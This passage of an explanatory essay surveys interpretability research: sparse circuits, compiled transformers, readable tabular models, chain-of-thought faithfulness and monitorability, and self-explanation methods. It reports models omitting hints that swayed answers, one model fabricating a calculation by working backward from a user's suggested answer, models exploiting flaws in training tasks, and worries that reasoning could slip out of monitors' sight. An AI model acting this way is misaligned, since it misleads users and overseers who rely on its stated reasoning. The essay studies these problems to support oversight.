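| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of the features' labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Nearly random" is a little misleading, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to an unrelated target, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The restricted autoencoders could also learn when each feature should be active, so they may have learned a good deal. The results show that high scores on these tests aren't enough to establish whether the directions are the model's own, but they don't prove that ordinary autoencoders find nothing real.

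### Several explanations for one network

Even perfect tests might not identify a single algorithm. Suppose a network has to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs, *a* and *b*, is true, and it contains two pairs of neurons:

- The first pair detects "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*", and the network subtracts the second result from the first.
- The second pair detects "*a* but not *b*" and "*b* but not *a*", and the network adds the results.

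Each pair contributes 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no. If the network answers yes whenever the total is at least 1, either pair is enough by itself. One researcher could remove the second pair, find that every answer is still right, and conclude that the network works by subtraction. Another could remove the first pair and conclude that it works by addition.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that such ambiguity is common in small trained networks. They used simple logical tasks like this one so that they could search through all the possible explanations. In one approach, they looked for parts of the network that reproduced its behavior and then interpreted them. In the other, they started with candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network's activations matched each step. With both, they found many incompatible explanations that passed the standard tests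 perfectly, including several interpretations of the same part of the network and several parts that matched the same algorithm.

An exhaustive search like this is impossible in a large model, so nobody knows how many explanations of such a model would pass. Researchers usually stop looking once they find one that works. More interventions, such as removing both pairs in the example, can rule out some explanations, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that the existing criteria guarantee a unique one. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if the goal is only to predict and control the network.

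### Complete understanding or useful tools?

Researchers disagree about that goal. Nanda, who worked out the modular addition network, now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 he and his colleagues said they were moving away from complete reverse engineering and toward specific safety problems. They proposed judging methods by their performance on measurable tasks, compared with simpler alternatives such as probes. Otherwise, they argued, researchers can spend years on explanations that look convincing without knowing whether they are making progress.

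Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had recently led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the more ambitious aim in the same month. He argued that people who understand why a model behaves well can better judge whether it will keep doing so in new situations. A tool that works on current tasks may fail without warning on a future model.

Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only weak evidence that it was safe, because their method could easily miss a problem. That is a reason to want a complete explanation of the model. But they also found that describing even simple answers faithfully seemed to require an enormous graph. A complete description of a large model might therefore be no easier to read than its weights, unless researchers find better units of description or train the model differently.

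Barez and colleagues include both positions among six directions for the field. The other four are studying how mechanisms develop during training, tracing behavior to its causes over time, using models to interpret themselves, and automating the research. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch serious failures that ordinary testing misses, and they present mechanistic interpretability as one of many approaches to safety.

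## What does it cost to make a transformer as readable as a rule?

A person can write an algorithm first and convert it into a transformer, instead of searching a trained transformer for one. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Gail Weiss and colleagues, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose instructions match what a transformer's layers can do. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) then presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

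### A program turned into weights

One of their examples has three lines. It calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line gives each x a 1 and every other token a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all the earlier ones. The third averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions. For the text "xacx", the program produces:

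| Token | is_x | Selected tokens | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | x | 1 |
| a | 0 | x, a | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | x, a, c | 0.33 |
| x | 1 | x, a, c, x | 0.5 |

Tracr works out which lines depend on which others and what values each variable can take, then translates the operations one by one. The first line works on each position separately, so it becomes a feed-forward layer. The other two lines move information between positions, so together they become an attention head. Its queries and keys select positions, and its values supply the numbers to average. Finally, Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and writes out the weights.

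The compiled model's stream has 14 numbers per token. Twelve describe the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. Each number has a name, like the entries in a rule-based system's working memory.

Lindner and colleagues also compiled programs that sort numbers and check parentheses, so the transformer's design doesn't prevent it from running a readable algorithm. But somebody has to write each program, which brings back the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model. Tracr therefore doesn't show that a readable version of GPT-3 exists.

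They also showed how training can undo this readability. They froze the compiled weights and used gradient descent to compress the 14 numbers into fewer dimensions. The model worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. With eight, the variables needed for the answer mostly kept their own dimensions, the letters a, b and c disappeared, and the position variables overlapped in superposition. A compressed version of the sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, while the compiled program had a separate dimension for every possible position, so the original labels no longer described it correctly.

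Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce the hand-written program either. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that when Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on tasks for which they had RASP programs, the attention matched the programs to varying degrees, and only partly for reversing a text. Transformers are therefore hard to read largely because of the solutions that training selects.

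In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to recover the original RASP code from compiled weights. It reproduced the code exactly in over 30% of cases, and over 70% of its programs behaved the same as the original. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes another approach, in which Dan Friedman and colleagues constrained transformers so tightly during training that each one converts directly into a readable program.

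### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a looser constraint, which limits only the number of connections. After every training step, their program keeps the largest weights in each table and sets the rest to zero. It starts with all the weights and gradually keeps fewer during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron in these models can take input from only a few places, which makes it hard to spread a concept over many neurons.

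The models have a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, and other OpenAI models generated the Python code for their training. Closing a string is one of the 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, that Gao and colleagues used to measure readability. In three of the others, the model has to decide:

- whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list
- whether a variable that holds a set or a string should be followed by `.add` or `+=`
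- whether a program should open a file for reading or writing, judging by the file's name

For each task, they *pruned* the model, searching for the smallest part of it that could still do the task. They replaced each removed part's activation with its average over the training text, so that it no longer responded to the input. They used gradient descent to choose which parts to keep, with a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

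The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, *dense* models with the same loss on Python code. When Gao and colleagues instead removed only the circuit, the rest of the model did the task badly. Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

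### The circuit for quotation marks

Gao and colleagues then chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day studying each by hand. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a very small part, such as one neuron or one entry of a head's key. The task uses strings that open directly after a parenthesis, as in `print("hello")`, where the parenthesis and the quotation mark form a single token.

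1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so it attends to the opening mark wherever it is. It uses the second neuron as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string. A positive result favors a double closing mark and a negative result favors a single one.

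This is close to the one-line rule a programmer would write. If the description is complete, the head should mostly ignore the apostrophe in `print("it's late")`, because it is a different token from the opening mark. Unlike the programmer's rule, which covers every string, the description doesn't cover strings that open without a parenthesis. Some of the nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in Python code.

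The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that somebody could find this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

### A failure predicted from the circuit

The circuit for nested lists averages instead of counting. Some entries in the residual stream mark each opening bracket. An attention head gives roughly equal weight to every token so far, so it averages these marks, much as the compiled program does for the letter x. A second head predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

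A programmer would see the mistake in this method at once. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. But after 40 tokens the nested list's average is only 0.05, and we would expect the model to wrongly predict a single bracket. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list raises the average, so it should cause the model to wrongly predict two.

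Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the full model, and both were correct. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, although the researchers had worked out the circuit in a sparse one. This is strong evidence that the explanation describes something real, since it predicted errors on inputs that nobody had used to find it.

The bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out other components that have another 1,217 connections. They also removed some redundant parts by hand and strengthened others to compensate.

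The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns its value. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that place and copies the type from there.

### The price in computation

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because of how graphics chips work. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Zeros scattered through a table break up those blocks, so sparse models have to rely more on the slower units. Gao and colleagues think better software and training methods could reduce the extra computation considerably, but they don't think sparse models of this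 kind will ever be as efficient as dense ones.

Training a large sparse model would take an enormous amount of compute. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so a sparse model of similar ability would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ if the same ratio held. That is roughly the range from GPT-4 to some of the largest training runs of 2025, but the resulting model would only have the abilities of one from 2020. Nobody has tested whether the ratio does hold. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

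Leo Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls having to train a special model "a terrible cost", but he accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean. He and his colleagues hope to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in leading models. They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark type and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

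Less demanding constraints have achieved less. Barez and colleagues describe a 2022 design from Anthropic in which strongly active neurons suppress the others in their layer. This gave more neurons a single recognizable meaning, but the suppressed neurons still carried many features at low strength, and a later rescaling step could amplify those features. Another method fine-tunes an existing model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens. The model performs almost as well as before and its attribution graphs become simpler, but the constraint applies only to attention.

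### Circuits that the model doesn't use

A small circuit can be readable without being faithful. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on short English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a less consistent advantage on the third.

He then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. Apparently, a search through many combinations of a model's parts can find one that does almost anything, whether or not the model uses those parts that way.

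In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model also did well when both names had the same gender, giving the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have relied only on the second name. But many of the pruned circuits failed almost completely on these same-gender sentences.

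Drori blames the pruning method and doesn't think these results count against sparse training. He also replaced removed activations with zeros, and he thinks the averages Gao and colleagues used may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits don't fully pass the strictest tests. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than for most because predictions based on it held for the full model.

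### Testing individual weights

Circuits cover only the tasks that researchers choose. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead sampled nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers of four small models and tried to explain each one. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. For one weight, the best rule was:

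IF the current token is "import" or "from" THEN the weight matters.

To test a rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applied, which had to restore at least 75% of the lost performance. Keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply could restore at most 25%. A rule also failed if it applied to more than half of all positions, since a rule that always applies would explain nothing. The rule also had to pass reliably on ten new samples of text.

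| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. The first column shows how easily a language model can write a convincing but wrong rule for a weight. For Pythia, 29 of the 30 rules failed the stricter test.

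A weight counts as "explained" here if a rule predicts when it matters, even though the rule doesn't describe what the weight contributes to the computation, like a MYCIN rule without its conclusion. Even by this standard, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model remained unexplained. Some of them may have a role that the rules couldn't express, since nearly all the rules looked at only two or three neighboring tokens and none could describe being inside an open string. The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules, differing by up to about 30 points on the less strict tests, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

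### Must a readable model be less accurate?

Sparse transformers fit the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. But Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones on tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous arrests, once researchers have prepared the columns carefully.

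One of her examples concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On records from Broward County, Florida, a learned list of three rules was about as accurate:

1. IF the person is a man aged 18 to 20 THEN predict an arrest.
2. ELSE IF the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses THEN predict an arrest.
3. ELSE IF the person has more than three prior offenses THEN predict an arrest.

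The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. Rudin argues that, in general, many different models usually fit a table of data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is especially plausible when the outcome is hard to predict, because there is then little extra pattern for a complicated model to capture. Neither COMPAS nor the three rules predict arrests very well.

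A readable model can also be safer than its accuracy suggests. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-learning program trained on the same data produced a rule that asthma *lowered* the risk. Hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment had lowered their death rate. Using the rule to give these patients less care could have killed some of them. The researchers chose not to use the network because it might have learned the same pattern and others like it that they couldn't see.

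Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to this problem in 2015 with an *additive* model. It scores each patient by adding the values of separate curves, one for each column, and a few terms for pairs of columns. A doctor can look at the curve for age or the term for asthma and correct it without changing the others. Given a random pair of patients, one who died and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did so about 85% of the time.

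Later comparisons mostly support a weaker version of Rudin's claim. In 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven other common methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. TabArena, a larger comparison that Nick Erickson and colleagues published the same year, ranked a leading additive model above linear models but below well-tuned boosted trees and the best neural networks. One of the strongest methods for small tables, TabPFN, is a transformer. The accuracy gap is often small enough that a hospital or court might accept it, but it isn't always zero. Either institution can train both kinds of model with little compute and measure the difference on its own data.

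### Why language is different

The columns of a table already have names, and people did much of the interpretation when they chose what to record. A readable model only has to combine these columns. In a text, the 17th token has no fixed meaning, so a model must first build useful features, such as whether a quoted string is still open. Rudin limited her claim about simple models to data that already has meaningful features.

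A language model can be readable if it only looks up which token tends to follow another. Gao and colleagues included such a table in their sparse transformers. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, each of which anyone can understand. But it can't close a string that opened several tokens ago. A table based on the last three tokens, with GPT-3's vocabulary, would need about 125 trillion rows, one for each combination. Almost none of the combinations would occur in the training data, and the table still couldn't close a long string.

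Rudin's argument that many models are about equally good could still apply to language. Some set of weights might make a transformer both capable and readable, and nobody has proved otherwise. A program can find the best short list of rules for a small table of data and prove that no better one exists, but there is no such search for language. Researchers using sparse training have found readable circuits only for simple tasks in small models, and Gao and colleagues accept that capable language models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

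## Can a transformer explain itself in words?

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and this chain of thought often looks like a rule trace. If a clerk asks whether Ana gets a free bus pass, the model might write, "Ana is 71, so she is a pensioner. She lives in the city, so she gets the pass." The trace of the welfare rules lists the same two steps. But a rule-based system records each rule when it fires, whereas a model writes its chain of thought by predicting tokens, as it does any other text. The model's design doesn't guarantee that the steps it describes are the ones that led to the answer.

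However, the model reads its own text as it continues, so the text can affect the answer, whereas deleting a rule trace would not change the conclusion. To test whether the text affects the answer, researchers could change it to "Ana is 71, so she is not a pensioner" and let the model continue. If the model now refuses the pass, its answer depended on the written step. If it still grants the pass, it had another way to reach the answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests in 2023, cutting chains of thought short, rewording them or adding mistakes. How much the answer depended on the text varied a lot between tasks.

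### When the text has to carry the reasoning

If a task needs more steps in sequence than a transformer's layers allow, the model has to pass some of the intermediate results through the text it writes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this the "necessity to think out loud" and distinguish it from a "propensity" to do so, a tendency to write out reasoning even when the task doesn't require it.

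When a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a task, we can only be sure that the text contains some information the model uses. A person might not understand that information, because a model could in principle give words its own meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, since they learned from human writing and tend to use words as people do. The text can also leave out reasoning done inside the model's layers.

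On easier tasks, the answer can come before the reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along parallel paths, then described the method people learn at school. Lindsey and colleagues found a more worrying case in the same model. A user asked it for 5 × cos(23,423), rounded down, and mentioned having got 4 by hand. Without a calculator, the model could not work out the cosine. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4, which reads like an ordinary calculation, but the attribution graph showed that it had worked backward from the user's 4 to get the 0.8. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3.

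### Testing with hints

Attribution graphs take too much work to check every answer, so most tests of faithfulness use hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they conclude that the hint influenced it, and they check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is

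(influenced answers that acknowledge the hint) / (all influenced answers)

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one test, they gave models example questions whose right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but they gave other reasons and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Across the tests, biases like this lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points.

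In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested *reasoning models*, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. When hints in the prompts influenced the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than the faithful ones. Training the models to get more answers right raised the rates somewhat, but they soon leveled off.

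*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One kind moved the wrong answer to position (A) and influenced very few answers. The other five added text to the question and changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then read each chain of thought and judged whether the answer depended on the hint. By this measure, the models acknowledged the hints 69.7% of the time overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

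Model size explained very little of this variation. Two models with 32 billion weights each had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. The kind of hint mattered more. The models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. This is a problem for anyone who wants an explanation, because models are swayed by an expert's opinion or an earlier answer more often than by a stolen answer key.

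### What counts as acknowledging a hint?

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier rate. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge may have been more lenient, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. In Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), he looked at the judging more closely by classifying the same 10,276 cases in other ways. One method searched for key phrases, such as "the professor suggested", and passed any text without them to a panel of three language models. The table compares its results with Sonnet's:

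| Hint | Sonnet | Key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

A search for key phrases alone gave an overall rate of 74.4%. The methods disagreed most about the professor hint. In 883 cases, the phrase search and panel counted the text as faithful and Sonnet did not; the reverse happened only twice. A model can write that a professor favors B, then argue for B on other grounds, so that the text mentions the hint but doesn't present it as the reason for the answer. The ranking of the models also depended on the method. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first with the phrase search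 and panel, but seventh with Sonnet.

Young recommends that researchers report a range of rates from several methods, but a range doesn't change the fact that all of these methods judge the text without looking at the model's computation. The definition of influence is also imperfect, because Young asked each question once with each hint, and an uncertain model might have switched to the hinted option for an unrelated reason. A text that didn't mention the hint would then count as unfaithful even if it was accurate.

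The differences are too large to support a single faithfulness rate for a model. But even under the most generous method, about one influenced answer in six had no acknowledgment of the influence, so the tests show that a chain of thought can omit something that changed the answer.

A user who doesn't see the chain of thought will learn even less. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but his prompts told the models to select exactly one answer, so many replies may just have been too short to include reasons.

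### Monitoring needs less than explanation

Korbak and 40 co-authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, accept that chains of thought are incomplete but argue that they are still valuable for safety. They propose automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of harmful behavior, so that a developer can block or review an action. Such monitoring has already worked on models that exploited flaws in their training tasks. These models often wrote in their chains of thought that they were doing so, and Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that monitors caught more of this behavior when they could read the chain of thought as well as see the model's actions.

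A monitor doesn't need every relevant step to appear in the text. Suppose a harmful plan takes five steps, and each has a 50% chance of appearing in the text, independently of the others. The monitor will see at least one step about 97% of the time. But someone who wants to know why a model rejected a grant application may need every step, because a single missing one could be the reason for the rejection.

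Researchers call this weaker property *monitorability*. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that a language model score two aspects of it, legibility and coverage. Legibility means a person can follow the text, and coverage means the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. These scores take little computation, but they don't measure faithfulness. The false calculation of the cosine is easy to follow and leads to the model's answer, so it might well score highly on both.

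Hint tests may also make models look less monitorable than they are on harder tasks. A model can use a hint like "the answer is B" without writing out any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues object that such tests mostly use simple questions and don't distinguish a model's need to write out its reasoning from its tendency to do so. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that explanations may be more faithful when a task requires reasoning. This is encouraging for monitoring difficult plans, but many everyday decisions, such as whether an applicant meets four conditions, are simple enough for a model to make in one pass.

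### What could make reasoning less readable

Korbak and colleagues describe monitorability as fragile, because it depends on how developers currently train and build their models:

- More reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from ordinary language, since this training rewards right answers whether or not a person can follow the reasoning.
- Rewards for the reasoning itself, for example for being short or inoffensive, could make it a less accurate record of how the model reaches its decisions.
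- Rewards for the final answer can have a similar effect indirectly, because the same weights produce the answer and the reasoning.
- New designs could let a model do long reasoning in its activations without writing it down.

If companies show the chain of thought to users, they may come under pressure to train it to look acceptable, which could make it less useful as an explanation. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation about whether companies should show it, but they do recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They also warn that if a task didn't require written reasoning, innocent-looking text is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

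In December 2025, OpenAI published a set of such measurements from 24 test environments. It found that most of the leading models were fairly monitorable and that longer reasoning generally made them easier to monitor. In early 2026, OpenAI introduced another test, CoT-Control, and found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

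### Measuring what can bypass the text

The effect of a new design is easier to measure than the effect of training. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable step. Suppose a model has 96 layers and writes 1,000 tokens. Information can get from the last layer back to the first only through a written token, so the longest stretch without one is 96 layers. If the model fed back a vector instead of a token, that stretch could be 96,000 layers.

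The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the depth of a Google model that revises a block of text over many rounds instead of writing one token at a time. The bound is 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if a person can read what passes from one round to the next, and 28.6 times if not.

Opaque serial depth measures how much reasoning a model's design allows it to do out of sight. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed standard for which written steps count as readable, so that developers can calculate the depth before training starts. A step counts if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, and developers have not since added other kinds of output or retrained the model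 to use the tokens as a code for something else. Among models with published weights, depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. The standard is meant to exclude the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the text becomes impossible to follow. Two models with the same depth could also differ greatly in faithfulness.

The question became a public dispute in September 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a *looped* transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several safety experts worried instead that other companies would copy the technique and take it much further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

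### Putting activations into words

Another approach is to train a model to describe its activations directly, though an early method needed no training. Researchers put an activation vector into a model's input in place of a word's vector and prompted the model to describe what the vector represented. Barez and colleagues point out that the model's training did not include such inputs, so its descriptions may be distorted.

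Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models for this task. They took features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama-3.1-8B, along with existing labels for those features, and trained a copy of Llama to produce each feature's label from its direction. On features it had not seen, its descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the existing labels. The method without training scored 40, and copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 59.

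Li and colleagues tested the *privileged access hypothesis*, that a model can describe itself better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, in the same way, and it scored 70 on Llama's features. The gap between the two models was much larger for ordinary activations, which have no existing labels. For these, another program used each description to predict where in a text the activation's direction would be strong, and the score was the correlation between the predictions and the real values. Llama scored 50 and Qwen 21, although the method without training reached 43.

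This advantage probably comes more from similar activations than from self-knowledge. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the same model, described the newer one about as well as the newer one described itself. A much larger Llama model scored only 13 on ordinary activations, but 34 after Li and colleagues trained a conversion between its activations and those of the smaller model. Agreement with the labels is also limited evidence, since even sparse autoencoders with nearly random directions can get good scores for their labels.

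Li and colleagues also trained models to answer questions that a researcher can check by experiment, such as whether a model's answer would change if certain words, like "Hint: B", were removed from the prompt. To get the right answer for training, they removed the words and ran the model again. The hint tests concern the same question, but this training rewards a correct report of the words' effect instead of a convincing reason. The models again predicted their own behavior better than other models did.

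Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that needs no labels. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the only training signal is how well the original activation can be reconstructed. The method works like a sparse autoencoder with a passage of text in place of the list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents with this tool did better than those with the alternatives in a benchmark where they had to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

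A description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be false as a reader would understand it. Training rewards any wording that helps the second model rebuild the activation, even if the words have come to work partly as a code. Sheffield and colleagues don't count text as readable steps if developers have strongly optimized it in this way.

### Descriptions that only repeat the prompt

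A model that describes activations may also appear to work without revealing anything about the computation. If the prompt can be reconstructed from an activation, the describing model can infer the prompt and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by giving a language model only the prompt. On common tests for these methods, this model did as well as or better than the methods that used activations. Good results on those tests are therefore poor evidence that a method reads anything beyond the prompt.

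A better test needs information that isn't in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used versions of a model that each concealed a different word. All the versions received the same instructions and the same user message, so only the activations could have shown which word belonged to which version. The descriptions for this shared text named the right word 12–25% of the time, even though the describing model had learned from the original model and had never seen these versions. Because the descriptions usually missed the word, a description that doesn't mention something is weak evidence that the model isn't representing it.

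### What a self-explanation can be trusted for

Barez and colleagues recommend checking any self-explanation against independent evidence. If a model's explanation for refusing a grant is the applicant's income, a researcher can change the income and see whether the decision changes. If the explanation includes an intermediate step, the researcher can alter the activations that represent that step. The explanation should also stay the same when somebody rewords the question, and the model's stated confidence should match how often its explanations are right.

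They consider self-explanations most useful for suggesting hypotheses, quickly deciding which cases to examine more closely, and communicating with people with different levels of expertise. A self-explanation can't rule out that something it omits influenced the model's answer. In the hint tests, most of the unfaithful texts probably looked complete to anyone who hadn't seen the hint.

A chain of thought can also be useful even if it is unfaithful. If a model writes a mathematical proof, a mathematician can check every line, and a correct proof remains correct however the model found it. The same is true of a calculation or a list of rules applied to agreed facts. In these cases the text justifies the answer, although it may not explain what led the model to it. Many judgments can't be checked this way, such as a model's statement that an applicant seems unreliable.

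Qing Lyu and colleagues combined the two kinds of system in 2023. A language model translates a question into a program, for example in Python or the rule language Datalog, and a conventional program runs it to get the answer. The trace of that run is as faithful as a MYCIN trace. But a transformer still does the translation. If it leaves out one of the welfare office's rules, the program will solve the wrong problem, and the trace will still be an accurate record of what the program did.

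## When a decision must be explained, can a transformer be used?

People need explanations for different purposes. If a bank refuses someone a loan, that person needs grounds to contest the refusal or needs to know what to change before applying again. A doctor who gets advice from a program mainly needs to know when to distrust it. An auditor needs evidence about the whole system, such as how often it makes mistakes and whether it treats some groups worse than others.

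An explanation can look helpful and still fail at one of these purposes. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients who had trouble breathing, some with a diagnosis from an AI model. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Some of the models were deliberately biased. For example, one diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

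An auditor who compares many decisions can find problems that no single explanation would reveal. In 2024, Donald Bowen and colleagues gave language models mortgage applications based on real data and varied only the applicant's race and credit score. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants at the same rate as white applicants only when their credit scores were about 120 points higher. Telling the model to avoid bias removed most of the gap. Each rejected applicant could still have received a sensible reason, such as a low credit score.

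### One refused loan

Suppose Eva applies for a loan. Her debt payments take up 45% of her income, and she missed a payment last year. The bank uses two rules:

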